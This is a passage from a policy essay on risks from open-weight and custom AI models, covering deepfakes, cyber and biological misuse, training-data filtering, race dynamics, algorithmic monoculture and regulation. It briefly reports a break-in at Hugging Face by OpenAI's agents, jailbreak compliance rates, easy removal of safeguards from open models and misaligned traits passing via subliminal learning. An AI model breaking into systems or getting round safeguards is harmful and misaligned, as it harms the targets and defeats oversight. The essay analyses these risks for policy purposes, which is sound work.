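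Publishing weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can delete a model's page, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. In 2023 Meta tried to limit who could obtain its first LLaMA model, but the weights reached the public anyway. Unlike a decision to withhold a model, a decision to publish one can't be corrected later. The danger can also grow after release, as people find better ways to train and use the model. However, a firm that never lets a custom model's weights leave its own servers can still delete them.

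### Sexual images of real people

Customisation matters more for this harm than for the others considered here. A general image model can draw people, but its training data contains few pictures, if any, of a particular student or office worker. Training it further on photographs of her produces a custom model that can make any number of pictures of her.

People faked sexual images of others with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping software, well before open image models existed. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2024 that open models added considerable risk. The older tools took more skill, whereas anyone can use a custom image model once somebody else has made it. Closed image generators can block sexual images of real people, but users who run an open model can easily get round the blocks.

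Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 custom models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Makers used the tag almost entirely for models that imitate real people, and users downloaded the tagged models nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 80% of the models were LoRA add-ons. According to their makers and online tutorials, making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

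The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 of the variants were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent.

For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not establish how many of the models were used to make sexual pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags. The true share is probably higher, because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives makers a reason to hide what a model is for. The count also leaves out privately shared models.

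The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, is finding more that was generated by AI. Its analysts discovered 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, up from about a dozen the year before, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the charity assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

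Children themselves are reporting more of it. In the same six months, a British helpline for under-18s received 420 reports from children that included sexual images of themselves they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Those reports cover images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

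None of the figures show which models made the images, so nobody can calculate what share came from custom models, unmodified open models or commercial "nudification" apps. The figures also depend on how hard analysts look and how many people know about the helpline. But a rise from a dozen videos to thousands in one year is too large for better searching alone to explain.

Defending against this harm is difficult because the base models are already on many computers. Kapoor and colleagues thought it impractical to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but feasible to act against specialised models and the sites that distribute them. Evidence from Civitai supports this. The site bans models that produce photorealistic pictures of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there. It allowed models of identifiable adults if the sample images on the page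 weren't sexual, and it hosted tens of thousands of them.

Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, half had uploaded only one, and their models made up about 4% of the total. A single user had uploaded 975. A site could therefore remove much of the supply by banning its most prolific uploaders, at least until they returned under other names. British law now goes further than site rules and makes it a crime to adapt a model to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison.

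### Cyber attacks

In cyber attacks, most of the danger comes from the base model's general ability. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to one part of the problem, automated searches for security flaws, and judged that open models added little risk. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. The researchers also knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to find flaws. Their conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved.

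Models have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about level at cyber tasks with closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

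Open-weight models trail the leading American models by more on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model on these tasks, using 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not reach the hardest stages of an attack.

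Kimi K3 also helped with offensive work without objecting, so an attacker would not need to customise it to stop it from refusing. He might still train it to handle one kind of target better, but most of the benefit would come from the model as released by Moonshot, its Chinese developer. A rule that restricted customisation but not the release of base models would do little to stop him.

Kimi K3's lack of resistance was its developer's choice, and open models vary in how well they resist misuse. The Manhattan Institute think-tank paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models tested. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted attempts to hijack AI agents at least as well as every DeepSeek model.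 Good safeguards in an open model will deter casual users, who may never try to remove them, but they offer much less protection against a determined attacker.

There is little public evidence about which models criminals use in real attacks. Naam, who advocates open models, claims that many current attacks come from people who have jailbroken closed commercial models. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because closed models are stronger and easy to rent. The available evidence is also likely to be skewed toward closed models, because their providers can spot attacks in their logs and publish reports, while no provider monitors a model that an attacker runs on his own machine. Reports about open models would probably be scarce even if criminals used them heavily.

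The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents needed no custom model or human criminal. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after frontier models' safeguards blocked their requests for help analysing the intrusion. Safeguards can therefore hinder defenders, and an attacker may still get past them by lying about his purpose.

This is a real benefit of open weights, and the test of marginal risk should weigh it against the help that attackers get. But a closed laboratory could also provide it by approving hospitals, banks and hosting companies in advance for a less restricted version of its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos for vetted cyber-defenders. That would work for large organisations that apply early, but a small firm that discovers an intrusion at midnight would probably still be better off with weights it already had.

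### Biological weapons

A custom model might help someone make a biological weapon by answering questions that a closed model refuses, or by drawing on specialist texts that a general model has not learned well. No such attack has occurred, so the evidence comes from experiments.

Much of the information an attacker would need is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Models have improved greatly since those studies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Someone with no experience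 may still be unable to carry out even a good protocol.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave some of the 153 participants access to AI models and the rest only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage).

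The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary person into a virologist in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Because so few people finished, a trial would need about 320 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate, and this one had about 77. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist might gain more from AI than a novice because she could carry out its suggestions, or less because she already knows most of them. The trial also does not show how much a model customised for laboratory work would help.

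The fourth step of the test therefore has no firm answer for biology. The possible damage is also far greater than in the other two cases. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people has the same expected toll as ten certain deaths, so even a small increase in the chance of a successful attack could be a large marginal risk. A trial of a few hundred people can't detect increases that small.

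### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because owners of open models can remove safeguards, the main technical defence is for the base developer to remove dangerous material from the training data. Training a model to refuse requests leaves its knowledge in place. If the model never learns the dangerous material, somebody who removes the refusals gets less dangerous information from it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the dangerous knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of the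 kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by the usual methods, which developers apply after the main training.

This result is encouraging because filtering protects a custom model without anyone having to monitor its owner. A clinic could fine-tune the filtered model to summarise notes without losing anything it needed, while an attacker would have to gather the missing knowledge and pay to train it back into the model.

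He might manage it, though. Three hundred million tokens is a modest amount of further training, and Cisco used billions to teach an open model about cybersecurity. The filtered models could also use dangerous information given in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could have the model explain them, much as a firm supplies its own files by retrieval. Filtering works best against people who don't know which documents to look for, and they are probably also the least capable of carrying out an attack.

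The method suits some harms better than others. Few users need a model to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a base developer can leave that out cheaply, although a vaccine researcher might miss it. Knowledge of software flaws is much harder to separate from the knowledge of how to write secure software. Filtering also can't stop somebody from making an image model of a classmate, because he supplies the missing knowledge himself with her photographs. (A base developer could remove sexual images from the training data, but owners could add those back too.)

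Filtering also depends on the base developer. A company cannot filter the training data of a model whose weights it has already published, and a downstream developer who wants a filtered base has to find one. If nine base developers filter their data and a tenth publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data, attackers will choose the tenth.

### The adaptation buffer

Neither safeguards nor filtering can keep a capability out of circulation for ever, so it may be better to prepare for its arrival. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for this in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model to reach a given level of ability takes so much computing power that only a few companies can build it. The cost of reaching that level then falls quickly, until many people can afford it. Toner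 calls the time between these two points the adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can use it to find out what the capability makes possible and put defences in place before it becomes widespread.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defence. If B is the length of the buffer and D is the time that defenders need, people are exposed for

max(0, D − B).

AISI estimates that the buffer, B, is roughly four to seven months for cyber attacks. A software company that can write a fix and get its customers to install it within three months is not exposed. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment is exposed for 17 to 20 months. With the 2025 buffer of six to ten months, it would have been exposed for 14 to 18 months. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that cheap and capable open models leave cyber-defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack.

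These figures measure the time until a capability appears in an open-weight model, and the capability may take longer to reach most attackers. The largest open models need expensive machines, so a criminal might have to rent computing power or wait for a smaller version. But the figures count from when a laboratory first has the capability, and defenders can't begin preparing until they hear about it. If a company kept a powerful model secret for three months, defenders would have only one month of a four-month gap left to prepare.

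A buffer of a few months would be far too short for biology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas even the fastest defence would take years. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. If he is right, society must build most of its biological defences before any model has this capability, or find a way to make the buffer much longer.

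Customisation can shorten the time defenders have to prepare for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models. A model that falls slightly short of such a capability might reach it if someone with good specialist data trains it further, just as Thomson Reuters' training brought Qwen closer to the frontier on legal work. Tests of open models as released would not measure this improvement, so they may overestimate that time.

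### The dispute over Kimi K3

These disagreements became a political argument in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. It performed almost as well as the American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. The administration complained about distillation as well as safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3.

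In July, technology companies responded to Kimi K3 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which called for preserving access to open-weight AI. The letter began with 25 signatories and now has more than 200. Most of its arguments concern cost, competition and independence from suppliers, but it also addresses misuse.

The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still think openness improves security overall. When attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and if a society relies on only a few of them, one failure can affect much of it. More people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have long done with open-source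 software.

The comparison with software holds only in part. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix, and most users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. When somebody finds that an open model will help build a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the weapon will keep the old one. Openness therefore helps owners who want their models to be safe, but it can't prevent misuse by owners who don't.

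Amodei replied three days later in a post for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepted much of the letter's argument about access, control and competition. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without preventing attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry them out.

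He wants chip controls on China, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests rather than a ban. The tests are the most relevant of these to custom models. They would check models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global and included China, but thinks limited cooperation might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

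The two sides agree on more than the argument over the letter suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both want targeted laws against the theft of closed models' abilities. Amodei rejected the claim that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, but the signatories had written more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

The signatories and Amodei differ on who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. That rule is sensible for harms that people can correct after seeing them. It works reasonably well for sexual deepfakes, since sites can remove specialised models and courts can punish their makers, though neither helps a victim much after the pictures have spread. It would work badly for a pandemic, because the weights would be on thousands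 of computers by the time anybody had demonstrated the harm. Amodei wants tests to settle whether a model is dangerous before it is released. His rule would also burden the developers of harmless models, and its value depends on whether the tests can predict what people will do with a model.

Every side has money at stake, not only the chip and cloud companies that profit when more people run open models. Google and OpenAI joined after the first version appeared, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined to sign. All three still depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes, so Google and OpenAI were not simply defending their main product when they signed. But Google also rents out cloud computing, and OpenAI has released open weights.

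Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal, and he opposed a ban that would have hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals. But the measures he supports would also help Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect the product that Moonshot is accused of copying. Mandatory testing would make open releases slower and more expensive, though Anthropic's models would have to pass the same tests.

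If governments do require such tests, custom models will make them harder to design. A base developer can show that its model refuses to discuss pathogens at release, but a downstream developer may remove those refusals within days. Testers would therefore have to remove the model's safeguards and train it further on specialist data, as a capable owner might, before measuring what it can do.

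## How risk changes as the number of developers grows

The danger from thousands of models depends on how dangerous each one is, which tests can measure, and on whether a harm requires one of them to fail or many. Adding developers makes the release of a pathogen more likely, because it takes only one owner whose model helps him, however well the others behave. But a loan applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects goes without a loan only if all the others reject her too, so adding developers may make that less likely, provided the new models make different mistakes from the old ones.

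### Harms that need only one failure

Write p for the probability that one developer's model causes a disaster within, say, ten years. If N developers succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Five developers that each pose a 1% risk have a combined risk of 4.9%. A thousand developers that are each ten times safer, at 0.1%, have a combined risk of 63%. To bring that back down to 4.9%, each of the thousand would have to reduce its risk to about 0.005%, or 1/200 of the risk from each of the five. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual risk from any developer.

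The formula assumes that all developers are equally able to do harm, but their abilities differ. For example, a firm can't use a model that only sorts invoices to start a pandemic. If each developer i has its own risk p_i, the total risk is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). With five laboratories at 1% each and 995 small developers at 0.001% each, the total is 5.8%, compared with 4.9% for the laboratories alone. So N should count only the people who could cause the harm in question. That number is already large for sexual deepfakes and is uncertain for biological weapons.

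The formula also assumes that the models' risks are independent. Suppose a thousand models inherited the same rare fault from one base model, so that either all of them fail or none does. If the chance of failure is 0.1%, the chance of any disaster is also 0.1%, not the 63% that the formula gives, although the disaster would happen in a thousand places. Accidents that start in a base model are partly correlated in this way. The formula describes deliberate misuse better, because bad intentions come from the owners, who are different people even when their models share a base.

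### Disagreement among well-meaning developers

The same arithmetic applies even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the best for the world, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. They misjudge its value in different ways. Whether a harmful step is taken depends on the person who most overrates it, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who overrates it enough to act.

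Suppose several companies each have an equally capable base model and must decide whether to publish the weights. Let V be the true value of publication to the world. Each company's estimate is V plus an independent random error, and it publishes if the estimate is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single company has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. With four companies, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

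Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and their restraint made no difference once he did.

The result holds only if one actor can take the step alone, the actors' errors are at least partly independent, and the step has the same value whoever takes it. These conditions fit the release of a dangerous base model quite well, but not a shop fine-tuning a model for its own stock control, which affects hardly anyone else. They would also hold less well if the companies all relied on the same safety tests, because the companies would then tend to make the same error.

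Having more people able to act helps when the action is good. With V at +1, a single cautious company would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, but at least one of twenty would almost certainly publish. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues from history that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice to defer more to the group might not have worked well in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have refused to. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that encouraging people to act alone did them good.

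That reply is speculative, but the case for caution about weights doesn't depend on it, since nobody can undo their publication.

The companies could also counter the curse without leaving the decision to one of them, by pooling their evidence or voting. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February. Companies that can't talk to one another can each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

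Twenty base developers could plausibly hold something like a vote, but many thousands of downstream developers could not. Giving each company a veto instead would let the most pessimistic one block a release worth making.

### Races between developers

In the calculations so far, p stays the same as N grows, but competition could raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

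Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, so

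s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en),

as long as µ is less than en. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each extra team makes any one team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

More teams also increase the danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and the average lead, µ/(n + 1), shrinks as the number of teams, n, grows.

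The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With µ at 6, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

Most downstream developers, such as Thomson Reuters or a clinic building a model to summarise its notes, are not racing to build the first transformative AI, so they don't belong in n, the number of teams in the race. Some might join if good open base models and automated training let small teams catch up with the leaders. They could also affect the race indirectly, because the leading laboratory may feel it has less time to spend on precautions if owners of open models follow a few months behind. The model can't be used to estimate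 the size of that effect, because it assumes a single race with a single winner and draws each team's capability separately, whereas the release of a good base model improves many teams at once.

### Harms that need many failures

Suppose ten lenders each use a model that wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants 5% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular creditworthy applicant is 0.05^10, or about 10^-13. If all ten lenders use the same model, the chance is 5%. Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component or an origin.

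Custom models with a common base might fall in between. Say that half of each lender's errors come from the base and hit every lender together, while the other half arise separately. The shared part alone rejects her everywhere 2.5% of the time, and the separate errors add almost nothing to that. In general, if shared errors occur with probability c and each lender otherwise makes its own errors with probability q, n lenders all reject her with probability

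c + (1 − c)q^n.

However large n grows, this never falls below c. Ten thousand lenders on that base would protect her no better than ten.

The average lender makes the same number of mistakes in each of these cases, but the mistakes affect different numbers of applicants. When lenders' errors are independent, 40% of good applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but practically all of them can get a loan somewhere. When all lenders share one model, only 5% are wrongly rejected, but they can't borrow at all. Most people would rather risk having to apply again than risk being unable to borrow.

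Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even without a failure that hits everyone at once. In the paper's model, two firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can rank candidates using its own reviewers or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's reviewers.

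A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, one excellent and two equally mediocre. Each firm's own reviewers rank the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking that candidate first 52% of the time, second 30% and third 18%.

- If both firms use their own reviewers, the first firm hires her with probability 50%. If it misses her, it has removed one mediocre candidate, and the second firm's independent list puts her at the top of what remains with probability 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%. Between them, the firms hire her 82.5% of the time.
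- If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, and she is among them 82% of the time.

Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the excellent candidate 41% of the time with the algorithm and 40.6% with its own reviewers. If its rival uses its own reviewers, the figures are 42.8% and 41.3%. So both firms switch, and both do slightly worse than if they had kept their own reviewers.

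The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the name below it. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate list. Kleinberg and Raghavan then prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm harms the two firms collectively, but they don't prove that every more accurate algorithm does. In the example, an algorithm that placed her in the top two 90% of the time would leave both firms better off.

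The loss may also be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it leaves the question open for other models. But average welfare can be high even when every employer rejects the same few people.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any of 20 firms. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have received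 none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people.

Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfair exclusion. The same researchers also found advantages in monoculture once they let each firm hire only one person and each person take only one job. Applicants who got an offer tended to get several, so they ended up at firms they preferred. Sending out more applications also gave people less of an advantage. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm when firms chose their models at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

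These advantages depend on a fixed number of jobs, where one person's rejection makes room for somebody else. They carry over poorly to lending, because a bank can usually lend to everyone who qualifies. When every bank rejects a creditworthy applicant, that person's loss doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else.

### How many custom models share a base

A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records has a custom model, but that model may still make errors much like those of another bank's model. By August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on its site and 82,506 from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Developers had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives.

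Recent development is even more concentrated than these totals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derivatives that other people built from them. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. At those shares, two new derivatives picked at random would come from the same family about half the time. If ten lenders chose base models in the same proportions, about seven would use Qwen.

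The number of derivatives is a crude measure of how many developers have made their own models, because it can include copies that someone has only compressed or merged with another model. The definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) includes such copies. Lambert and Brand exclude some common formats of compressed copies and anything with five downloads or fewer, which makes their shares more informative than the raw totals. Most public models also have very few users. Hugging Face (2026) found that about half the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads, and that the 200 most popular, 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. None of these figures include firms' private models, which may be the ones used to decide on loans.

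Alibaba has published more than 460 models under the name "Qwen", in several generations and many sizes, and two of them may have started from different weights. Models with different brand names can also share a base. The Manhattan Institute points out that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, so a lender that chose an American model to differ from its competitors might have the same base as they do.

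Some faults already found in base models could spread this way. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by CrowdStrike, a security company, in which mentioning Tibet or the Uyghurs made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even when the subject was irrelevant to the task. In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The institute wants more American open models and chose examples that support its case. Both sets of tests also used the models as released, so a custom version might no longer have the fault. But a firm that fine-tunes one of them to write billing software would have little reason to check whether mentioning Tibet makes its code less secure.

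### How similar the errors are

Sharing a base makes models' errors more alike, though by less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked at random. Pairs with the same base architecture agreed about 7.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and pairs from the same company about 6.6 points more often.

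Most of the agreement remains even when two models come from different companies and have different architectures. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the problem could grow as models improve. On a second set of 71 models, average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

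Some of the overlap in errors is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would also choose them. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and results on exam questions may not carry over to loan applications. Still, a lender can't assume that it has avoided its rivals' mistakes just because it started from a different base model.

Open-ended writing shows the same tendency. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes many models will keep culture varied, and it is relevant to Thinking Machines' picture of AIs that develop differently and learn from one another. It is weaker evidence about safety, since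 two models can use the same metaphor without sharing a dangerous fault.

Shared errors also weaken the testing meant to catch them. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In some cases the effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. A firm that fine-tunes a Qwen model and tests it with a larger Qwen model is therefore likely to miss some of the faults the two models share.

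### Traits that pass between related models

Models built on the same base can also become more alike after they have been trained separately. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used them to train a second model with the same base. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, although the lists never mentioned animals. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases.

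A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training move it a small distance Δ_T. Write J for the matrix that records how the model's outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

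Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, so that Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs were about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other behaviours. The argument would not hold if the student started from different weights than the teacher, because the same change in weights would have different effects in each model.

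A downstream developer runs this risk when it distils from a relative of its own base model. Suppose one firm carelessly fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, and a second firm trains its own copy of the same base on that model's answers. The second firm could read every answer, find nothing wrong and still pick up the first model's fault. The two models must start from the same weights, which models in the same family don't always do. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a much larger one, for example, have different starting weights. But because so many developers work from a few popular models, the most convenient teacher will often be a close relative.

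### Where real diversity would come from

The surest way to get models that fail differently is to start from base models that different organisations have trained separately, on different data. The Swiss public model is a good example. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a less clear one, because its last phase of training used data from other open models, which may have taught it some of their mistakes. Nationality is a poor guide to whether models share faults. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten models that handled the most text on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. Models from separate Chinese companies can have quite different technical faults while all following Beijing's rules on political content.

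Lenders could also differ in what they look at. If nine lenders judge applicants by their credit history and a tenth looks at the money going in and out of their accounts, the tenth may approve a recent immigrant whom the others reject for having no history. That would help even if all ten used the same base model. But ten lenders that fine-tune different base models on records from the same credit agency may all repeat the agency's errors. A lender could also have a person review a sample of rejections without seeing the model's score, which would give some applicants an independent second judgment.

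Whether any of this works can be measured. Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisations behind public leaderboards track how similar models' errors are, since they already have the models' answers. For the ten lenders, somebody could run all ten models on the same few thousand past applications from people who went on to repay, and count how many every model rejects. If the models' errors are independent, there should be none. If all ten reject the same 2%, the lenders share a fault, however different their models look.

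A small number of independent bases would provide most of the benefit. In the earlier case, where half of each lender's errors come from its base, all ten lenders reject a good applicant 2.5% of the time if they share one base. If they are split between two bases whose faults are independent, the figure falls to 0.025², or about one in 1,600. With three such bases, it is about one in 64,000. The true improvement would be smaller because of the correlations that Kim and colleagues found.

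Each new base model also adds an organisation that can train a powerful model and might release a dangerous one. If each organisation had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, going from one to three would raise the total risk from 1% to about 3%. Accepting that increase for the sake of loan decisions would be absurd, but a country might accept some added risk to keep its hospitals, banks and power companies from all failing at once. It should at least get independent base models in return. Another thousand custom versions of one popular model would give a thousand more users access to it and leave its inherited faults largely unchanged.

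## What regulators can see, require and enforce

A regulator who wanted to run ten lenders' models on the same past loan applications would first have to find out which models the lenders use. To govern a model, an authority must be able to do four things:

- find the model;
- identify a person or company that answers for it;
- judge whether it meets the rules;
- have it changed or withdrawn if it doesn't.

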